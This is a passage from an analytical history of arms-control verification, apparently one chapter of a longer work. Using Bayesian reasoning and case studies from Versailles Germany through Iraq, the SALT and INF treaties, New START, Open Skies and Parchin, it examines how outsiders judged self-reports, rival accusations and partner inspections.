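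Former Soviet weapons scientists later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, where they were told that the American programme was continuing. According to the KGB, the United States had closed its government laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. A tour of the old laboratories could not disprove this, since they would have looked the same whether the work had moved or ended.

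American agencies made the problem worse by giving the Soviet Union reason to doubt Nixon's public promise. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviets false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

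It is less clear how much the disbelief mattered. In their history, summarised in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. But Leitenberg also reports finding no mention of the American deception in the Central Committee documents he has seen, which date from 1986 to 1992.

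Some Soviet officials had their own reasons for wanting a programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, and colleagues recalled him saying that the party would pay for a weapon but not for ten medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably used the supposed American programme to win them over. They had no strong evidence to contradict him. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that it did not exist. If so, some officials really believed in the American programme and others only claimed to because it suited them. In 2016 Zilinskas described the story as still current under Putin.

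### How an honest party loses

A state that gives up weapons usually wants something in exchange, such as an end to sanctions or similar restraint from a rival. If it disarms alone and others doubt its word, it may get nothing in return.

A state that destroys its weapons in private may be unable to prove it afterwards. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a state has destroyed its bombs, and then sees an empty bunker. The bunker would be empty if the state had destroyed the bombs, but suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it would also be empty if the state had moved them. By the odds rule that O'Neill used, the outsider's belief that the bombs were destroyed should rise from 50 to only about 53 per cent. Now suppose the state had instead invited inspectors beforehand to count the bombs into a furnace, and that a cheat could deceive them only one time in ten. The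 outsider's belief should then rise from 50 to about 91 per cent.

A government that corrects its own earlier statement gives others reason to suspect that it is still holding something back. When Syria's new government added a hidden factory to the declaration, it made the document more accurate but also confirmed that the earlier versions were false. The correction was easier to believe because the government had changed.

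Frequent false accusations weaken the incentive to comply, as the inspection game in the previous section showed. Iraq remained under sanctions for twelve years after it had destroyed most of its banned weapons. Another government in its position might conclude that it would be no worse off keeping its weapons.

### The nuclear promises of 1991 and 1992

In September 1991, with the Soviet Union breaking up, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These "presidential nuclear initiatives" were political statements, not a treaty, and included no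 inspections. Each government reported on its own progress.

By the middle of 1992 the United States had announced that its withdrawals were complete, and Moscow had brought the Soviet tactical warheads in other republics back to Russia. Russian officials have said that Russia cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters, but American officials have said since at least 2004 that it has not kept all its promises, especially those about ground forces. No outsider has been able to count the warheads, so the disagreement continues more than thirty years later.

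The initiatives were still worth having. The two governments had spent nine years negotiating their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but they exchanged these promises in just over a week. Each also had reasons to act whatever the other did. The United States no longer had much use for short-range weapons in Europe, and both governments feared losing control of warheads as the Soviet state collapsed. Unverified promises can work when each side already wants to do much of what it promises. They are less useful for the remaining commitments, where Russia's performance is in dispute.

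### Why outsiders believed South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and began a seventh. In early 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them, and they did so with no foreign witnesses. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, as a state without nuclear weapons, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material that autumn. It did not disclose that some of this material had come from bombs until de Klerk told parliament in March 1993. By then officials had shredded the weapon designs and many other papers.

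By September 1993, the IAEA had reported finding no sign that South Africa's list was incomplete or that any part of its weapons programme survived, even though the country's approach resembled Iraq's mistake.

The inspectors checked de Klerk's account. South Africa gave the agency the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium for the bombs. These let the inspectors estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant had produced and compare that with the existing stock. They also checked that the natural uranium that went into the plant matched the enriched and depleted uranium that came out. The agency added nuclear weapons specialists to its team, examined records of the dismantling, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, and visited the buildings where the bombs had been made and stored. In the Kalahari desert, inspectors watched workers disable two shafts that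 South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests. The government also promised access to other places on request.

South Africa's claim was also easier to check because dismantling a bomb leaves the same amount of uranium, which inspectors could still weigh and analyse two years later. Iraq's anthrax offered no comparable evidence. South Africa was probably also easier to believe because outsiders could see why it might want to be rid of the bombs. Its white minority government was preparing to give up power and wanted to end the country's isolation.

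South Africa verified its own dismantling, but others believed it only because an outside agency could check the result afterwards. Some doubt was unavoidable because estimates based on years of plant records have a margin of error. Lost documents also made the programme's history harder to reconstruct.

### What reached the record

| Case | How outsiders learned the truth | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
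| Soviet biological weapons | A defector, then a new government | 17 years from the convention's entry into force |
| Italian and German warships | An accident, then defeat in war | About 5 years for the *Gorizia*, 8 for the *Bismarck* |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Inspectors in part, then the fall of the government | Unfinished after 13 years |
| Iraq's secret destruction | A defector, inspectors and an invasion | 13 years |
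| American biological weapons | Public disposal and visits, which some Soviet officials dismissed | Some Russian officials still dispute it |
| Russian tactical nuclear weapons | Nobody outside Russia has established it | Unfinished after more than 30 years |
| South African nuclear bombs | The government's disclosure, then inspection | About 2 years from joining the treaty |

In most of these cases, the government that made the promise also controlled the best evidence, and others obtained it through events that no treaty had provided for. Inspectors helped in Syria and Iraq, but they struggled wherever the government decided what they would see. South Africa's case was resolved the fastest, and it was the one in which a sitting government chose to hand over its records and open its sites.

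These famous cases are not a fair sample, because cheating enters the record only if someone discovers it. Suppose that twenty states cheat in secret, and that each has a 3 per cent chance every year of a defection, an accident or a collapse that exposes it. After twenty years, historians would know about nine of them, on average, and not the other eleven. They would also underestimate how long cheating can last, because the longest deceptions would be the ones still going on. Stable governments with loyal officials would be especially likely to be missing from the record.

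The cases also leave out honest states. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have never faced a serious accusation, and historians have little to write about when a government keeps its word without a dispute. The cases can therefore show how a state's report about itself fails to convince, but not how often such reports are false.

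## What happened when the stronger side inspected the weaker?

A government that checks its own disarmament controls the evidence, so outsiders discount its reports. If a stronger rival does the checking, the evidence no longer depends on that government's honesty. But the rival has its own interests, and the weaker state seldom has the right to inspect it in return.

### Allied officers in Germany

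The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control supervised the disarmament of the army, the navy and the air force. According to Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987), they could send inspectors anywhere in Germany. Under the treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the military commission could choose where Germany handed over its weapons, supervise their destruction, and demand any document it thought necessary. Germany paid for all of this and could not inspect French or British arsenals in return.

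The inspectors oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, but the German army hid much of its other activity. It put extra soldiers into "labour battalions" that supposedly did civilian work. This force, nicknamed the Black Reichswehr, reached between 50,000 and 80,000 men before it disbanded in 1923. From 1921 German officers also cooperated secretly with Soviet Russia, where the inspectors had no right to go, and later trained there with the aircraft and tanks that the treaty had banned.

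The inspectors also needed some cooperation from the Germans, which they lost after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Inspections largely stopped for about a year. When the military commission carried out a general inspection between September 1924 and January 1925, it met sharp resistance and reported that the military situation had changed little since 1922.

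The Allies withdrew the military commission on 31 January 1927. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, France's most senior soldier, announced that Germany had fully met its obligation to disarm. Time's *Momentous Transition* called this untrue and said that Foch knew it. It argued that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe, and that the Allies had decided to settle for that. The commission's findings stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of them published in November 1933, ten months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Germany's Obligations*, the findings described hidden weapons, a militarised police force and new fortifications.

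A rival that inspects may choose to overlook violations. By 1927 the British and French governments wanted better relations with Germany, and announcing a breach would have obliged them to act. They accepted Germany as compliant even though their own officers had found that it was not. The League of Nations then had the right to investigate Germany, but never used it.

The unequal terms also gave Germany a grievance. The treaty had presented German disarmament as the start of a general limitation of armaments, but no general limitation followed. Hitler's government used this to justify leaving the World Disarmament Conference in October 1933.

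### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an International Atomic Development Authority take over the production of atomic materials everywhere. The authority would license and inspect all atomic facilities, including American ones, and no state could veto its own punishment for a violation.

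The rules would eventually have been the same for everyone, but Baruch insisted, as Dorn recounts, that the United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines, laboratories and factories were, and the Soviet government could not have taken that information back if the Americans had then refused to disarm.

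Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied within a week with the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force, with little provision for verification. In 1947 the Soviet Union added an international commission with its own inspectors, but put it under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The commission was apparently meant to start work only after the bombs were destroyed, so the United States would have had to give up its only advantage before inspectors could check that other states were complying.

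Each government had good reason to distrust the order of steps the other proposed. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about fifty in 1948. The Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Under either plan, the side that moved first would have been exposed if the other stopped halfway. Neither plan broke the exchange into smaller steps that both sides could take together.

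Soviet diplomats accused the United States of wanting "control without disarmament". The word "control" added to the difficulty because, as Dorn notes, the Russian word apparently means checking on something, whereas the English word can also mean having power over it.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its communist allies in Southeast Asia with poisons made from mould. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described attacks from the air, some with a sticky yellow liquid, followed by illness and death. The American government alleged that these weapons had killed more than ten thousand people. If the accusations were true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

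The physical evidence included yellow spots on leaves and stones. An American university laboratory reported finding the toxins in some of the samples. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and several colleagues then found that the spots consisted largely of pollen from local plants, and that the grains were hollow, which happens when bees digest them. Honeybees in the region fly out in large numbers and defecate together, often too high for people below to notice them. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley were caught in one of these showers in Thailand.

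Defenders of the accusation suggested that Soviet chemists had added pollen to carry the poison into victims' lungs, but this did not explain why the pollen had already been digested by Southeast Asian bees. The US Army's chemical laboratory and its British counterpart at Porton Down also tested samples but could not confirm that they contained the toxins.

UN investigators could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. The American government has never withdrawn the accusation. The bees explain the yellow spots but not every illness that refugees described, and a few researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place. But the specific charge against the Soviet Union depended heavily on the toxin results, which other laboratories did not reproduce.

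### The search of the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. Under American pressure, countries in the region refused to let the ship dock, and it spent 24 days in international waters. Saudi and American inspectors then searched the cargo in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals.

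China's denial was weak evidence, since China could have made it whether or not the accusation was true. But the American accusation named a ship and a cargo, so a search could settle it, whereas no search of Laos could have settled the question of yellow rain.

China and the ship's owner bore the cost of the mistake. The United States said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and declined to apologise. No treaty obliged it to pay for the unjustified search. The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature that January, and its inspectorate did not start work until 1997.

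### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991 to 1998, while the IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, but it borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on American intelligence, including spy plane photographs.

The inspectors could not have done as well without American help. In June 1991, American satellite images led them to a military base near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying undeclared equipment for enriching uranium.

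Iraq kept moving documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors, and from the mid-1990s UNSCOM teams listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how. The security units that hid the material also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped an inspector find a hidden archive could also help a foreign government find Saddam or choose targets for an attack.

Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had taken over much of the eavesdropping, and that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the inspectors' remote camera system without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials said their intelligence work had supported the inspections. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspections for their own ends, including finding out where Saddam was.

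The inspections had already ended when the newspapers published their reports. The inspectors left in December 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days that month. The targets of the bombing included the security units whose methods UNSCOM had been studying. Iraq let no UN weapons inspectors back until November 2002, except for routine IAEA checks on its declared nuclear material.

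The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had raised this objection in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. Dorn recounts that Khrushchev called the proposal a "bald espionage plot" and said the West wanted to locate Soviet rockets and choose the moment to attack. Such complaints can be an excuse for secrecy, and Iraq had often accused inspectors of spying while it hid things from them, but the American operation made the accusation partly true. The operation gave any other state a reason to refuse similar inspectors, though it did not make UNSCOM's findings about weapons false.

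### The case for war in 2003

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. By then, inspectors had been back in Iraq for ten weeks. A new UN commission under Hans Blix was looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, for nuclear work. The table compares four American claims with what the inspectors reported before the invasion and what investigators concluded after it. President George W. Bush had attributed one of the four claims to British intelligence.

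| Claim | What inspectors reported before the war | What investigators concluded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | The evidence pointed to ordinary artillery rockets | The tubes were for rockets |
| Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa | Documents about a deal with Niger were forgeries | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
| Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories | Inspectors had seen vehicles for testing food, but no sign of banned work | The main source had made up his story |
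| Iraq had a stock of chemical weapons | Inspectors had found no stock, but Iraq had not accounted for all its old material | Iraq had no stock, only scattered old shells |

The IAEA recognised the Niger documents as forgeries soon after the United States handed them over, using only the documents themselves. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

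Experts at the US Department of Energy, which designs American centrifuges, also thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The public version of the intelligence assessment, released in October 2002, mentioned this disagreement only briefly, so outsiders could not tell that the people who knew most about centrifuges were among the doubters.

Blix listed questions that Iraq had failed to answer, and his inspectors found that one type of Iraqi missile could fly further than the UN allowed. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under their supervision before the invasion began on 20 March. The inspectors confirmed this breach but failed to confirm several other alleged breaches, which is some evidence that they were not simply siding with either government.

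### A satellite agency for everyone else

In most of these disputes, states that were neither accuser nor accused had to rely on someone else's account of the facts. In 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency as a partial remedy. The French Government (1978) pointed out in its memorandum to the General Assembly that only two countries were collecting detailed images of the Earth wherever and whenever they chose. It wanted to make the technology available to all.

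The agency would begin with a centre for interpreting images that the satellite powers supplied, then add ground stations to receive data directly from their satellites, and finally launch satellites of its own. A state that suspected a breach could ask for an investigation, but the agency would need the consent of the state under suspicion. The Security Council could also order an investigation.

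Governments sent in their opinions the following year, and the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979) prints them. Austria wrote that nearly all states were unable to observe the nuclear weapons that endangered them, while the superpowers could verify each other's. It added that in a crisis, a superpower expecting the worst of its opponent might misread its own images and start a war by mistake, which an independent reading might prevent. Spain warned that the agency would not be fully effective until the third stage, because before then it would depend on others' satellites.

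A group of government experts studied whether the agency could work. In a first report, which the United Nations published in October 1979, they estimated that images showing details three to five metres across would reveal large weapon systems. Identifying most types of weapon would require details of about half a metre, which only a few national satellites could then provide. Satellites could not monitor compliance with some treaties, such as the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. The experts called independence an essential guarantee of objective analysis.

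Their full report was the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). Dorn gives its cost estimates in 1980 prices. The interpretation centre would cost about $8 million to set up and $25 million to $30 million a year to run, and ten ground stations would cost another $60 million to $80 million. Three satellites would bring the total to around $1 billion. A system with a satellite that could manoeuvre for a closer look would cost $1.5 billion over ten years. Even the most expensive version of the agency would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual arms spending.

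The United States replied that the agency would be "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that the agency would be unable to act if its members had to agree unanimously, and that if they voted, many states would refuse to let a majority judge matters of national security. It also argued that the agency would lack the other secret information analysts need to interpret images correctly, and that states would not hand over images that revealed how good their satellites were. The United States concluded that the parties to an agreement could best verify it themselves.

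These were serious difficulties, but they were not the only reason for the American position. Stansfield Turner, who was director of the CIA at the time, later decided that the position had been a mistake. Dorn quotes him as writing, "We wanted exclusive control over the data".

The Soviet Union and the United States both abstained from the first votes on the proposal. In December 1982 the Soviet Union voted against it, while the United States abstained again. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions. According to Dorn, the Soviet government objected that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament, and that its legal status was unclear. No government went on to propose a treaty, and the agency was never created. Private companies now sell images at least as detailed as the experts wanted, so states without satellites can check some claims themselves.

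### Which accusations deserved belief?

Powerful accusers have sometimes been right, and these cases do not show that they are usually wrong. The Allied officers in Germany were right about the hidden weapons. American satellite intelligence about the trucks near Fallujah was correct. The United States was also right in 1980 when it said that an accident with biological weapons might have caused the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk.

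The accuser's past record would not have been a reliable guide to whether an accusation was sound. The United States made its sound accusation about Sverdlovsk only eighteen months before its weak one about yellow rain, and its intelligence about Iraq was much better in 1991 than in 2003. Meselson's record was also mixed. He was right about the bees, but in the 1980s he found the Soviet story about infected meat plausible, though he later led the team that disproved it.

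The behaviour of the accused also did little to show whether a charge was true. China denied the charge about the *Yinhe* and the Soviet Union denied having a biological weapons programme, but only China was telling the truth. Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991, when it had a great deal to hide, and was still evasive in 2002, when it had little.

Outsiders would have done better to ask whether the evidence would have looked much the same if the accused were innocent. Yellow spots appear wherever these bees fly, and armies buy aluminium tubes for rockets. Undeclared uranium equipment on trucks fleeing inspectors is much harder to explain innocently. It also helped when someone with no stake in the accusation could examine the original material, such as the samples, letters or cargo. Doubts deserved particular attention when they came from the accuser's own side, as they did from Porton Down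 and the Department of Energy.

In the missile example from the second section, an accusation from the hostile rival, B, left C only 55 per cent confident that there had been a breach. Suppose neutral inspectors follow up every accusation, and their errors are independent of B's. C's confidence then rises to about 96 per cent if they also find a breach, and falls to about 11 per cent if they find none. B's accusation is useful here because it shows the inspectors where to look, even though C should not rely on it alone.

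The result depends on how well inspectors can find what a state has hidden. American officials argued in 2003 that Iraq was skilled at concealment, so a failure to find weapons proved little. If inspectors missed 90 per cent of cheats instead of 10 per cent, C's belief in a breach after a clean inspection would fall only from 55 to 53 per cent. The argument was logically sound, but it was weaker for claims that named a place or an object. Inspectors could examine a tube or a letter however well Iraq hid everything else, and those claims failed when they did.

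Some correct accusations could not pass any of these tests at the time. The accusation about Sverdlovsk was true, but independent investigators could not get into the city, so a careful outsider had good reason to remain undecided for more than a decade.

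## When has checking by rivals or partners worked?

A rival that checks compliance with a treaty wants to find violations, so it has reason to search thoroughly. This can also tempt it to exaggerate or spy, as some accusers in the previous section did. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other's nuclear forces for half a century, and several groups of friendly states have inspected one another. In many of these cases, the findings proved accurate.

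### Satellites and a private commission

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Together they became known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Neither agreement allowed inspectors. Each government used its own satellites and other sensors to count the other's silos, submarines and radars. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy, protected this monitoring through the ban on interference and concealment mentioned in the first section. The American physicist Garwin and the Russian physicist Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting such monitoring.

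Complaints went to a Standing Consultative Commission, where a small team from each government met in private. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department report on the disputes of the first seven years, which lists eight questions from the American side and six from the Soviet side.

In 1973 the Americans noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design, which would violate the freeze if they were for missiles. The Soviet side said they were for launch control. The Americans could check this by continuing to watch the sites, and in early 1977 they accepted the explanation and closed the matter.

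American crews working on missile silos covered them with shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Soviet Union complained because its satellites could not see underneath. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. The Soviet Union likewise removed a large net from over a test silo after the Americans objected, although it denied that the net broke the agreement.

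Some of the questions concerned real lapses. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers and acknowledged the delay before the Americans raised it. It then agreed to hold back new missile submarines until it caught up.

American officials also checked their suspicions before making them public. In 1975 they investigated signs that something like a Soviet laser might be blinding American satellites, and traced the signs to large fires at broken gas pipelines. The government never accused the Soviet Union of blinding the satellites, though several newspapers did.

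Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that privacy had kept the exchanges candid. Privacy also meant everyone else had to rely on what the two governments chose to disclose. The State Department had reason to present the Soviet record favorably in its July 1979 report, because President Carter was then asking the Senate to approve a second SALT treaty.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

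The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors at incoming warheads. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, after American satellites photographed it. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, put the site more than 450 miles from the nearest border. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

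Outsiders could see the problem without trusting the Reagan administration, because the radar's position and direction were hard to reconcile with the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) recounts that prominent American supporters of arms control, including former defence secretary Robert McNamara, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. Their view was more persuasive than the administration's because they would have preferred the Soviet Union to be innocent.

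Soviet officials knew that the charge was correct. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote in a December 1986 note, since published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that workers had begun to take it down by the following May.

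The Americans were less reliable about the radar's purpose. Many thought it was a step towards a nationwide missile defence. Two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later wrote that the military chose the site mainly to save money, because a permitted location such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Shevardnadze gave the American secretary of state much the same explanation in September 1989.

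The admission came six years after the accusation. The private commission could not settle the dispute, and the Soviet Union gave way after the United States refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union also made charges about American radars in Greenland and England, but the United States argued that those sites were older than the treaty and kept them.

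Some American charges were weaker. By 1985 President Reagan's government was alleging Soviet violations in nine cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) says most of the early American questions about the ABM Treaty concerned its "gray" areas.

### Inspectors at the missile bases

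Satellites could not count missiles inside buildings. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side send inspectors to the other.

The governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, and inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists. The United States made 114 of these first inspections and the Soviet Union made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists, because the Soviet side had far more sites. By May 1991 inspectors had watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

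Up to 30 inspectors from each country also lived outside the gates of a factory in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked vehicles that came out. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to former missile sites at first, then 15, then ten until 2001. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records that each side had made 105 of these visits by June 1994, all that the treaty had allowed by then.

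Each side limited its demands because it would have to accept the same inspections. American negotiators at first wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time. When the Soviet government accepted the idea in 1987, American officials had to consider Soviet inspectors arriving at American weapons plants and intelligence sites, and the United States settled for narrower inspection rights.

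The narrower rules protected secrets but left gaps. Inspectors could not search unlisted sites for missiles, and inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Russia put a missile on display in January 2019, but American officials stayed away because a static display could not show its range. The United States left the treaty that year, citing Russian violations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains.

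The START treaty of 1991 extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had the right to inspect American sites, though Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) notes that Russians did most of the inspecting. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads.

Under New START, each side told the other how many warheads it had put on each missile. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads, as long as inspectors could see how many there were. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, both countries used all 18 in the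 first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces.

Suppose one side had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. The ten random checks made each year would together have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of these missiles, and inspectors could carry out the checks without learning how the warheads worked.

### Evidence that both sides could examine

Each government still interpreted most of its satellite evidence in secret, but the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 gave its members access to the same aerial pictures. More than thirty states, many without satellites, agreed to let one another fly over their whole territory in unarmed aircraft. Before a state could use an aircraft, specialists from the other members could examine it and test its cameras, which were not allowed to show details finer than 30 centimetres. Officers from the observed state flew along,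 and both states received the images. Any other member could buy a copy. No state could make more flights than it had to accept.

These rules addressed much of Khrushchev's objection to Eisenhower's earlier proposal, because the observed state knew in advance what the cameras could see. They also gave smaller states part of what the proposed satellite agency would have offered. The parties still disputed access. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and elsewhere, and left the treaty in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021.

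Scientists had tried something similar with nuclear tests. In May 1986, during a pause in Soviet testing, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near both countries' test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet site, alongside Soviet colleagues who had the same data. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during nuclear tests. They could still record earthquakes, and later that year they recorded chemical explosions of known size.

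The recordings helped with a dispute between the governments over a US claim that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Some American seismologists thought the US estimates were too high, because the old, hard rock of Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, where the United States had developed its formula. Data from Kazakhstan supported the seismologists. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's test site, which gave both a better way to estimate the size of a bomb from the size of the tremor.

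### Inspection by partners

A partner may have the opposite bias to a rival and overlook a violation to avoid embarrassing a friend. The Soviet Union made this objection to Euratom, the atomic energy community that West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded in 1957. Euratom's inspectors checked that civilian nuclear material stayed in its declared uses. Soviet diplomats called these checks "self-inspection" during the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s.

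They were partly right. Euratom employed officials from several countries, some of which had reason to fear a German bomb, so West Germany was not inspecting itself. But to a government outside the Western alliance, Euratom looked like a single party vouching for itself.

Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA settled the dispute in a 1973 agreement. Euratom kept its own inspectors and accounts. The IAEA could use their work, but it had to be able to take its own measurements and reach its own conclusions. The two sets of inspectors often did much the same job, so in 1992 the organisations agreed to share more equipment and work, while the IAEA continued to reach its own conclusions.

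Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals. In the 1980s each had a uranium enrichment programme that the IAEA did not inspect, and both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. Their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear facilities, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Later that year both countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that let it inspect the plants too.

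The IAEA's role mattered in 2004, when Brazil hid the centrifuges at a new plant behind screens, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The IAEA negotiated for months before it accepted an arrangement that let inspectors account for the uranium without fully seeing the centrifuges.

ABACC is weaker evidence for inspection by partners than it may appear. Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and begun to cooperate before the agency existed, and neither had built a bomb, so its inspections may have confirmed trust more than they created it.

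### The samples from Parchin

In September 2015 Iranian technicians collected samples for the IAEA at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The agency suspected that Iranian engineers had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building there before 2004. Iran refused the agency's 2012 request to see the building, and satellite images then showed workers altering the building and moving soil around it. The sampling was part of an arrangement to answer the agency's old questions before that year's nuclear agreement took effect.

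Critics in the United States objected that Iran was collecting the evidence in its own case. A technician could have wiped the wrong surface or switched a sample. The details of the arrangement were confidential, so outsiders could not judge its safeguards. Iran also had more than three years to clean the site before the sampling.

The IAEA replied that the Iranian technicians had worked under its monitoring and that the procedure met its usual standards. It matters much less who collects the samples if inspectors choose where to take them, watch by camera, seal them and have them analysed elsewhere. Iran helped collect the evidence but did not judge it, so this was not self-verification.

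In December 2015 the IAEA reported that the samples did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals. They contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had worked with nuclear material there. The sampling procedure was evidently good enough to contradict Iran's account. But the IAEA also reported that Iran's earlier work at the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. Better control over the sampling could not have solved that problem.

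### What restrained the checkers

In all these cases except Parchin, the inspectors' own governments had to accept similar checks, and a weak accusation could provoke another in return. The Allied officers who inspected Germany in the 1920s faced no such restraint.

Equal rights to check each other would have meant little to a state that could not use them. The United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites, so each could test the other's explanations. Argentina and Brazil did not, but both had engineers who understood enrichment plants.

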